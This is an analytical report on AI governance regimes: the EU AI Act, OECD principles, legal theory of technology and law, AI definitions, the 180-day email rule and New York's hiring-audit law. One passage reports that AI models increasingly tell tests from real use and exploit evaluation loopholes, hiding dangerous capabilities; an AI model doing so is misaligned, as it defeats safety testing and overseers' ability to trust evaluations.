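# Which AI Governance Regimes Survive Rapid Capability Change, and Which Fail Quietly

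## What it takes for a rule to outlast a change in technology

AI governance consists of the public and private rules that guide how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. These rules include statutes, international declarations, technical standards and developers' promises about their own conduct. A *regime* is a set of such rules together with whoever applies, enforces and revises them.

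Lawmakers write rules for the AI systems they can see, and those systems change faster than most law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in 2021. The final text was published in July 2024, Parliament and Council amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect only in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A *capability jump* is an increase in what AI systems can do that is large relative to the time a regime needs to revise itself, and a seven-year cycle leaves room for several. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy, and most thought AI development would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. They reached no strong consensus on whether the AI Act's approach would prove future-proof.

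### The systems and how they changed

A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The term in EU law is "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model". *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Inference compute* is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers or acts.

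A *reasoning model* uses extra inference compute to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An *agent* is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's files, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both in its review of the evidence, which more than thirty governments and international organisations support with expert advice.

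Four changes have tested the rules since 2022:

- November 2022: OpenAI, a US developer, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that put a foundation model in the hands of the general public. People used the one product for homework, legal drafting and code, which made it hard to place under rules that sort AI by its intended purpose.
- Late 2024: reasoning models arrived, OpenAI's o1 among the earliest. By July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.
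- 2025 to 2026: agents spread into ordinary work, programming above all. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues report, they could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.
- 2026: developers produced models with strong cyber abilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and governments had to respond with the rules they had.

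Until recently, these gains came mostly from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra compute at the time of use. A model can therefore become more capable after its developer has finished building it, just because someone lets it run for longer. A rule based only on the size of the training run does not account for these newer gains. A rule that takes effect at public release does not cover models that a company uses only in-house, and outsiders know especially little about those.

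### What a rule consists of

Every rule has a *trigger*, the test that determines whether it applies to a given system, company or use. The trigger usually depends on a definition, such as that of "AI system". The rule also has a *duty*, which is what those it covers must do or refrain from doing, and an *enforcer*, who applies it, though in some regimes the enforcer can only ask for a report. Finally, it has a *revision procedure*, which can range from a committee's yearly review to a full act of parliament. Some rules add an emergency power, which lets an authority act before the ordinary procedure is complete.

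AI regimes fall into three broad families, and the main difference between them lies in the duty.

Voluntary principles, including companies' own safety commitments, state what people ought to do and attach no penalty. The standard example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It applies broadly, to all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who only operate one. It states its duties with the word "should", as in the principle that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle. An OECD committee reports to the organisation's Council on how countries are carrying out the Recommendation, first after five years and regularly from then on. The Council can revise the text without waiting for those reports.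 On 8 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, it rewrote the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the principles apply to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

Technical mandates are binding duties to test, document, label, secure or report. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. Source code is exempt, and so is output that passes only between machines. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 to systems that were already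 on the market. Revision is slow by comparison. The review clause as first enacted, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, requires the Commission to evaluate the list of systems in Article 50 by August 2028 and every four years after that.

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that are banned outright. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse for a low score. The bans apply to uses, so the size of the model makes no difference. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs amending, but its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that only new legislation can amend it. The Act also has a list of high-risk uses, which it permits under conditions. The Commission may add or remove entries on that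 list by *delegated act*, a measure that avoids the full legislative procedure.

Real regimes combine the families. For example, a voluntary code of practice accompanies the marking duty in Article 50. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to prove compliance, while those that don't must find other adequate proof and may face more requests for information.

### Four tests of survival

That a rule is still on the books tells us very little. Whether it has survived a change in technology depends on four questions, one for each of its parts:

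1. Does the rule still cover its target?
2. Does the duty still reduce the harm?
3. Does anyone apply it?
4. When one of these lapses, does somebody revise the rule?

The first question is about the rule's trigger, which can miss things its drafters aimed at (*under-inclusion*) or catch things they did not (*over-inclusion*). For its first yearly review of the AI Act's bans, completed in May 2026, the European Commission sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents by the part of the law, if any, that dealt with them. It found a gap in the bans' coverage of AI systems that were generating sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. The Act already banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that neither ban applied, because these systems do not manipulate the victim into doing anything. This was under-inclusion, since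 the wording missed a kind of harm the bans were meant to prevent.

A duty can also lose its effect even when everyone it covers complies. Safety testing is a worrying example. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer could run every required test on such a model, file the results on time and still learn less from them than it would have two years earlier. The cause need not be technical. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describes "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the committees, documents and reviews that a regulator expects but leaves its practices and risks largely unchanged.

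A rule can also take effect before anyone is able to enforce it. The AI Act's first eight bans took effect in February 2025, but the provisions for enforcing them did not apply until August 2026, eighteen months later. In May 2026, member states were still designating the authorities that would enforce the bans.

That delay affected the fourth test. When the European Commission asked member states whether the list of bans needed changing, most saw no need, repeatedly explaining that enforcement had not begun and there was little practical experience to judge by. This is a reasonable answer, but a regime that does not apply its rules collects little evidence that they need revising. On the sexual images, other evidence was enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June 2026 as part of a wider package of amendments. The ban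 has applied since 2 December.

### Quiet and open failure

A rule fails *openly* when an amendment, delay, repeal, lawsuit or public breach makes its breakdown visible. It fails *quietly* when it falls short on coverage, harm reduction or application, but nobody revises it and nothing signals the problem. The text stays in force, and companies may even follow its exact wording.

A transport ministry might require a human operator to approve each route that a delivery-drone program proposes. At first the program proposes forty routes a day, and the operator reads them all and rejects a few that pass too close to a school. Then the firm installs a much better program, which proposes nine thousand a day. The operator still has only eight hours, so he clicks "approve" on every one. At the yearly inspection, the log contains a human approval for every flight, and the inspector records full compliance.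 The rule has failed quietly, because it still covers its target and the ministry still applies it, but it no longer provides the protection it did.

Suppose a state bans schools from using "essay-grading software". General-purpose chatbots then appear, and teachers start pasting essays into them. Two courts disagree about whether a chatbot counts as essay-grading software, newspapers cover the dispute, and the legislature suspends the ban for a year while it clarifies the term. The rule has failed, but openly, so everyone concerned knows that it needs repair and roughly where.

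Open failure looks worse than quiet failure but is often healthier. Legislators who amend a rule admit that the old text fell short, and the regime as a whole can survive, as the EU's did over the nudifier apps. Delay is a less reassuring example. In 2025 the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that were to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Partly for that reason, legislators then postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement was public and set new dates, but it also left the harms those rules address in place for longer.

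Quiet failure is hard to study because it leaves so little trace. Compliance records do not help much, since one would expect a full set both from a rule that works and from the drone ministry. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) uses "robustness" for a closely related idea, whether policies and institutions keep working when their underlying assumptions fail, and warns that a policy can meet a company's internal compliance standards and still fail under a real shock. Finding a quiet failure requires looking at the harm itself, as the Commission did when it went through incident reports. Even then, some cases stayed unresolved because the reports held too little information to tell whether a ban applied.

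### Why lasting is not the same as being good

None of the four tests measures whether the rule was a good idea. A ban that keeps a useful medical tool out of hospitals could cover its target perfectly, be enforced diligently and last for decades, and patients would be worse off throughout. The second test covers only the harm the rule was meant to prevent, not the rule's own drawbacks. The risk of a bad rule lasting is half of what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for governments: those that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

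Vague rules have a different advantage because they contain little that can go out of date. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and it is hard to imagine an advance in AI that would make "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe" obsolete. But that sentence carries no penalty, and it is hard to name a product it would have kept off the market. *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's account of the 2024 update, presents the non-binding form as a strength because countries with very different circumstances can all adopt the text. This argument has some merit. The OECD's five-year review, also from 2024, found that governments were using the principles as a reference in their own policymaking, and a non-binding text may have considerable indirect effect if it shapes binding law elsewhere. But the committee in charge of the principles conducted the review,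 and its finding that they remain relevant is much better evidence on the first test than on the second.

Precise rules tend to have the opposite problem. A numerical limit or a named technique is easy to check, but new technology can easily make it obsolete. Even so, a rule that cuts a harm sharply for three years and then needs replacing could well be worth more than a principle that stands for thirty years and changes nobody's behaviour. The experts in *Governing rapid technological change* divided over the AI Act along similar lines. One respondent called it "Too complex, definitions too broad and ambiguous", while others took the same breadth as a sign that it was flexible enough to last. Both could be right, because broad wording makes a rule more likely to apply to a new kind of model but also gives the company that built the model more room to argue that it has already met its obligations.

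## How technological change breaks legal rules

Most laws apply to new technology without trouble. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses pointed out that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Traffic rules written before electric windows existed still apply to cars that have them. When a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email was a signature, it followed earlier cases about telegrams and had little difficulty. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), Bennett Moses concludes from such examples that the legal problems technology causes are "relatively rare and quite specific".

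### Four recurring problems

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, compares railways, computers, genetic testing and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and finds the same four problems in each.

The simplest case is new conduct that may need its own law. The first baby conceived by IVF was born in 1978, when no British law explicitly authorised the technique. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) recounts that Parliament set the ground rules twelve years later, in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

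Courts may also apply old law in ways nobody can predict. When a Tennessee couple divorced and fought over their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children and gave them to the mother. An appeal court ordered joint control, and the state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property. Sometimes new technology splits a legal category in two. Before IVF, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to specify whether "mother" meant the birth mother or the genetic one. Careful drafting reduces ordinary vagueness, but it can't do much about a distinction that does not exist yet. The category "AI system" has the same weakness, since what people count as AI keeps changing.

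The third problem is that new technology can make a rule over-inclusive or under-inclusive. Suppose a city bans vehicles from driving through a park because they are noisy and dirty. The ban would cover a future "bubble car" that is silent, clean and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but it may not cover a noisy "hover car" that travels above the grass without touching it. Every rule fits its purpose imperfectly, and legislators usually accept this in exchange for a rule people can follow. But they make that trade-off with existing technology in mind, and it may no longer be acceptable when the technology changes.

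Finally, a rule can become obsolete, and Bennett Moses describes three ways this happens:

- People stop doing what the rule covers and do something similar instead. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then involved digital tape. Most copying moved to the internet, outside the Act.
- The reason for the rule disappears. A California law of 1872 presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Blood tests made that presumption hard to defend, and the state changed it in 1980.
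- Enforcement becomes too expensive, as when drivers buy radar detectors or athletes take drugs that no test can find.

These problems differ in how much attention they attract. Uncertainty tends to produce lawsuits, because each side has an argument worth litigating. Over-inclusion produces complaints from people the rule covers by accident. The response to under-inclusion is harder to predict and depends largely on whether the people it harms know about the harm. Record companies could see their sales fall and complained loudly. But a healthy job applicant might never have learned that an employer rejected them because a genetic test predicted a future illness. Bennett Moses found that US disability law probably did not protect such applicants, because it covered present impairments. Congress closed that gap in 2008.

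### Why "technology" is a poor target

Bennett Moses thinks officials should ask how existing law ought to change as people make new things, do new things and organise themselves differently, which is usually called *sociotechnical change*. Leenes (2026) quotes her question in *Regulating the new*, a textbook on technology regulation. When something new arrives, officials tend to ask how to regulate it, which she thinks is the wrong question.

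The railways show why the distinction matters. Leenes describes how trains led to standardised time (Pittsburgh once had six local times), created a need for the telegraph and allowed firms such as Standard Oil to become national monopolies. Even a very good safety code for locomotives would have done nothing about the monopolies.

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, applies the idea to AI in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Rayón-Viña's (2026) review of the book, Maas separates four layers: computational techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications people build, and the effects on behaviour and power. For example, a language model is a technique, fluent conversation is a capability, a companion app is an application, and teenagers confiding in the app instead of their friends is an effect. Developers can replace the technique in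 a year while the effect continues, so a rule tied to the technique is likely to become outdated first.

Maas also asks regulators to identify the kind of problem they face before choosing a legal tool. He lists six: ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes in society, benefits to be shared, and disruption of governance itself. The last covers cases where AI changes how the law itself works, such as what counts as evidence or how a court attributes intent. Rayón-Viña objects that such analysis requires skills and coordination that many public administrations lack. The objection is serious because a regulator without technical staff may find it much easier to write a rule about a named product.

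### Acting too early or too late

Effects are also the last layer to appear, so a regulator who waits for them may act too late. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

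Gary Marchant, a US law professor, calls the growing gap between technology and law the *pacing problem*. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that technology is accelerating while many legal frameworks rest on a static view of it and the institutions that could update them are slowing down. Thierer (2022) concludes that regulators cannot oversee every innovation and stretch their staff and budgets too thin when they try. Faster lawmaking would not fully solve the problem, because even a quick legislature can fail to notice that a law has stopped working.

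Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, calls the result *regulatory disconnection*. In *Rights, Regulation and the Technological Revolution* (2008) he distinguishes two forms. In descriptive disconnection, the words of the law no longer match the technology. In normative disconnection, the technology raises doubts about the values behind the law.

The 1990 embryology Act is a good example of the descriptive form. It defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to clone mammals by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg, which involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 an anti-abortion campaigner persuaded the High Court that the Act did not cover cloned human embryos, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along, because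 Parliament had meant to control the creation of embryos outside the body. The failure was highly visible, and Parliament and the courts repaired it separately.

Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, sort the doubts in such a case into three kinds. *Application* uncertainty is about whether the existing rule covers the new thing, here whether a clone is an "embryo". *Normative* uncertainty is about whether the rule still achieves its aims. *Institutional* uncertainty is about who should decide, here a court or Parliament. They add that while the doubt lasts, officials must either permit the new activity or restrain it, and that choice determines who has to campaign for a change in the rules. If officials permit it, the people it harms must do the campaigning. Where those people are scattered and the companies are few and rich, a mistake in the companies' favour would probably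 last longer.

Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection II*, discuss a proposal that Britain's food regulator should review its legislation every three years to keep up with nanotechnology. They doubt that this is the best possible approach, but they see no method guaranteed to work. The flexibility that lets a rule follow a technology also makes it harder for people to know what the law requires of them.

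### The text stays and the effect goes

A legal rule can fail even when its wording still applies, because new technology can remove obstacles that the rule relied on but never mentioned. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, explains this with an idea from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. People who make a rule have a typical situation in mind, its *imagined regulatory scene*, which includes these obstacles. With an ordinary camera, the photographer usually stands nearby and the subject can object, turn away or build a fence, so privacy law needs to provide only limited protection. A drone can carry a camera over the fence while its operator stays too far away to be shamed, so people have less privacy even though the law has not changed.

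Harry Surden, whose work Kaminski discusses, calls these obstacles "latent structural constraints". US court records were open to the public when they were on paper, but searching them took so long that much of what they contained was private in practice. Surden would have lawmakers replace a lost obstacle with a legal one. Kaminski notes the counterargument that this approach is conservative because it treats the balance before the technology as the right one. Still, it gives regulators something definite to look for. Language models can quickly do a lot of reading and writing that used to take people hours, so any rule that relied on that work being slow is worth checking.

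Political scientists call the general pattern *policy drift*, in which a policy's text stays the same but its effect changes because its setting does. Jacob Hacker developed the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), a study of American social policy. The main public programmes survived attempts to cut them, but employers scaled back health coverage and pensions, leaving families with risks that the system had once spread more widely. A count of repealed statutes would have shown little of this change. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen list drift among the ways institutions change gradually, and stress that an institution needs active maintenance to keep doing the same job.

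Drift is also political, because those who benefit from it only have to block updates to the rules, which, in a system with many veto points, is usually easier than passing them.

Drift is the closest existing theory to quiet failure, which is drift that nobody is measuring. The US federal minimum wage drifted, but not quietly. It stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025 while prices rose by about half. Anyone could compare the wage with a price index, and campaigners and politicians argued about it throughout. AI rules seem especially prone to quiet failure because few of the harms they address have a comparable measure.

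### Can better drafting prevent it?

The usual remedy is *technology neutrality*, which means drafting a rule around conduct or effects instead of a named technology. The legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), and Chris Reed, in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), found that the phrase covers several aims, including making the law last and not favouring one product over its rivals. Koops advises making a law abstract enough to last but concrete enough that people know what it requires.

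Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show how hard it is to write a technology-neutral rule. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favours one technology. A law that requires every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road is better, because any braking system can compete, but it would still ban a hypothetical car that brakes poorly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. More general rules last longer, but they eventually become too vague to change what anyone does. A law that "All must act so as to preserve human life" would never become obsolete, but it wouldn't lead any manufacturer to build a safer car. She recommends making a rule as general as it can be while still having practical effect. Limits on market power can be quite general, but vehicle safety rules have to be much more specific.

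Neutral wording can also favor a particular technology without naming it. The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures gave its strongest legal recognition to signatures that met a list of conditions. The list named no product, but it closely described public-key cryptography with certificates, so it would have been hard for another method to qualify.

In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the American law professor Paul Ohm argues that technology-neutral laws can let surveillance powers last too long. US law let police record the numbers dialled on a telephone line with very little scrutiny from a judge. In 2001 Congress rewrote the power to cover "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which brought in data about emails and web traffic. A power tied to one technology becomes less useful as people abandon that technology, and the police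 must ask the legislature for a new one. This is a good argument about powers over citizens, but a much weaker one about duties that protect them, because companies have no reason to ask the legislature to restore a safety duty that no longer binds them.

Broad wording also leaves more decisions to the courts. The US Copyright Act covers public transmission by any device or process "now known or later developed". Aereo rented each customer a tiny antenna and streamed broadcast television from it, arguing that every stream was private. A federal appeals court sided with Aereo in 2013, but the Supreme Court ruled against it six to three in 2014, largely because the service resembled cable television. Aereo was bankrupt within months. The law still applied to the new technology, but its requirements had been uncertain for two years.

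Lawyers know this trade-off as the choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle a rule's content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while courts settle most of a standard's content afterwards, as with a ban on "excessive speed". Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule makes sense for conduct that happens often and in much the same way. A standard ages better because the judge can use what is known when the case is decided. But that advantage depends on cases reaching a judge, and if nobody litigates a standard for AI developers, most of its content could remain unsettled for years.

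Bennett Moses recommends relying on institutions more than on wording. The legislature sets a broad goal, an expert agency writes and updates the detailed rules, and courts interpret both according to their purpose. In the United States, she counted on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Agencies can still update rules where Congress has clearly given them the power, but they have lost much of their ability to settle what an unclear old statute means.

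Scholars disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that law "must not chase" technology, because forecasts are unreliable and early statutes invite industry capture and biased enforcement. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) dispute this view in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, arguing that AI is too opaque and autonomous for general principles to suffice. The case for general law is strongest where an injured person knows who caused the harm and can sue, and weakest where victims can't tell that anything happened. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* rejects the search for permanent wording and favours adaptive regulation, with rules designed to change.

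### The 180-day email rule

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 illustrates most of these mechanisms. Congress passed it partly because the federal wiretap statute of 1968 was under-inclusive. That statute defined interception as "aural acquisition", meaning listening, so it did not cover messages between computers.

Under the 1986 Act, investigators needed a warrant to get an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, and a judge must find probable cause to issue one. For older email, they could use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, or a court order with a lower standard of proof. With either the subpoena or the order, they were supposed to notify the customer, but they could delay the notice.

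The 180-day line made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive, and people generally downloaded their mail to their own computers, after which the provider deleted its copy. A message still on the provider's machine after six months looked abandoned, and a House committee report compared it to a business record held by someone else. The provision named no device and would have passed most tests of technology neutrality, but it still depended on the technology of the time, because 180 days was a sign of abandonment only while storage was scarce.

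A gigabyte of disk space cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s and around ten cents by 2010. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage, 500 times what Hotmail then offered, and encouraged people to stop deleting their mail, which millions did. Congress had drawn the 180-day line for abandoned messages, but without anyone voting for the change, it now left years of private correspondence with less protection.

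The drift was also hard to see from outside, because the people it affected often did not know about it. Steven Warshak ran an Ohio company that sold herbal supplements. In 2005 federal investigators used a subpoena and then a court order to obtain about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant. They did not tell him until May 2006. He challenged the search after a jury convicted him of fraud. In December 2010, in *United States v. Warshak*, a federal appeals court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in email stored with a provider, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government take such email without a warrant. The court still let the prosecution keep the emails, because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith, and it upheld most of his convictions.

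The ruling exposed a quiet failure 24 years after the Act passed, but it bound only the federal courts in four states. Google, Microsoft and other large providers began to insist on warrants everywhere. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that there was no principled reason to treat email differently once it was 180 days old. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant for email of any age. The Senate never passed the bill, so the protection of Americans' older email continued to depend on a regional court ruling and email providers' policies.

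## Legal definitions of artificial intelligence

Most AI laws begin by defining AI, and their duties don't apply to systems outside that definition. The criteria a definition uses determine how well it continues to work as the technology changes.

### What a definition can hinge on

Some definitions list techniques, such as machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. A list is easy to apply because developers know how they built their products. It can go out of date when someone invents a new method, but this has happened less than one might expect. Chatbots, reasoning models and agents all rely on machine learning, so a list from 2015 that included it would still cover them. A more common problem is that lists also include old methods that ordinary software uses.

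Other definitions compare the machine with a person. *What is AI* quotes the computer scientist Philipp Slusallek, who defines AI as systems "able to perceive, learn, communicate, reason, plan and simulate". Such definitions shift as machines improve, because people revise their idea of what requires thought. Chess seemed to require it until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and few people would now call the chess program on their phone intelligent. Joanna Bryson, another computer scientist, defines intelligence as doing the right thing at the right time, under which writing counts as the first AI artefact in history. Her definition may be good philosophy, but it is too broad for a statute.

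A definition based on autonomy covers systems that act without much human involvement. If it requires a high degree of autonomy, a company can avoid it by adding an employee who approves each output, but a definition that requires very little autonomy covers nearly every program.

Definitions can also list a system's outputs, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. This kind of definition applies whatever method the system uses, but a list written before generative AI may leave out text and images.

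Finally, a definition can depend on the system's function in a decision. New York City passed a law in 2017 on algorithms that its agencies "used to make or assist in making decisions", according to *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019). This wording works well for new technology because it covers any tool that helps someone decide. But applying it requires finding out how people used the tool, which often only the users know.

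### How the EU rewrote its definition

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act combined techniques with outputs. To count as an AI system, software had to use at least one listed technique and pursue "human-defined objectives" by producing something like a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content, as Stanford HAI's *The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) sets out. The techniques were in Annex I, under three headings:

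- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The Commission would have been able to update the annex by delegated act.

This definition already covered large language models, the kind of model that ChatGPT runs on, although people often assume it failed because its drafters did not foresee ChatGPT. A large language model is a deep neural network that learns from data to predict the next word, so it is machine learning under the first heading, and the list of outputs already included "content". The proposal lacked a category for models with no single intended purpose, and legislators added one later.

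One fault of the definition was that it was too broad. Under the third heading, a shop's program for forecasting demand from last year's sales could count as AI, and critics complained that the definition covered almost every computer program.

The other was the phrase "human-defined objectives". Developers choose a language model's training goal, but nobody writes down all the goals it later pursues, some of which come from patterns in the training data. A provider could have argued that no human had defined its model's objectives, though this might well have failed because a user who types a request also sets an objective. The argument would have been stronger for agents, which choose many of their own intermediate goals.

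The Council, which represents the member states, narrowed the definition in its text of December 2022. It dropped statistics and optimisation and moved the remaining techniques from the annex into the definition. It also deleted "human-defined", required "elements of autonomy" and added "generative AI systems" after "content".

Parliament removed the techniques from the definition altogether in June 2023. It took most of its wording from the OECD's 2019 definition, which described a "machine-based system" with varying levels of autonomy, but changed the objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones. Like the OECD's 2019 list of outputs, Parliament's did not include content, although ChatGPT had been released half a year earlier. Parliament's list began with "such as", so a court would probably have read content into it anyway.

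The OECD's November 2023 revision settled both points by adopting "explicit or implicit objectives" and adding "content". It also specified that an AI system *infers* from the input it receives how to generate outputs. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act the following month and used this text almost word for word in Article 3(1).

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. "Machine-based" includes quantum computers and biological systems that can compute. A program has enough autonomy if it produces an output that no human exactly specified. Adaptiveness, the ability to keep learning in use, is optional because the Act says only that a system "may" have it. That leaves inference as the element that separates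 AI from other software.

The European Commission first published its guidelines on the AI Act's definition of AI in February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, systems that learn to predict the next piece of a sentence use an AI technique. The guidelines are much less clear about older software. They count expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, but they exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves if it scores positions by fixed rules.

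The guidelines also exclude "basic data processing", one sign of which is many years of established use. A technique may therefore count as AI while it is new and stop counting once it is familiar, although a biased CV filter can do just as much harm after twenty years of use.

### Two definitions in US law

Congress has written two general definitions of AI. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019 gives five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one. They include systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", systems designed to "think or act like a human", and sets of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task. Another covers software agents that achieve goals by planning and acting, so the definition, written in 2018, also covers the agents of 2026. Its breadth did little harm at first because the section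 was about organising the Pentagon's own AI work.

The second definition, in 15 U.S.C. 9401, comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress copied the OECD's 2019 wording, including "human-defined objectives" and a list of outputs that omits content. It added that AI systems perceive their environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. The OECD corrected its definition in 2023, but the statute did not change. In October 2023, President Biden used the statutory definition in his executive order on AI and had to define generative AI separately.

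American and European officials have also disagreed about whether simple systems count as AI. In 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies that no system was too simple to qualify under the 2019 definition, though it excluded programs that only follow rules written by people. A year later, the European Commission's guidelines excluded systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match.

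### New York City's hiring law

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 to deal with bias in software that screens job applicants. The law defines the tools it covers by their function, and the company using a tool decides whether the definition applies. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city.

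The definition in the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* combines all the approaches except autonomy and likeness to human thought. A tool meets the definition if it derives from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, if it issues "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and if employers use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

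The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its 2023 rule defined those last words narrowly. The law applies if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The same software can therefore require an audit at one employer but not at another. A score that counts for 40% of a decision is covered if two other criteria count for 30% each, but not if a recruiter's opinion counts for 60%.

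Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. That autumn, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students check 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker would. The employers were a random sample, drawn mostly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

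These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the definition, or might have hidden a bad result. Some may have sent notices only to people who applied, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit but argued in a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

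The audits that were published looked suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated anything lower as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios the study collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people who worked in auditing said many tools on the market fell short, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

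Employers had good reason not to publish their results. The largest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and still comply.

The study covered only the first few months, and mostly employers that hire graduates for professional jobs. By November 2024 the number of known audits had grown to 116. But finding more audits would not have solved the main problem, which was that nobody knew how many employers needed one.

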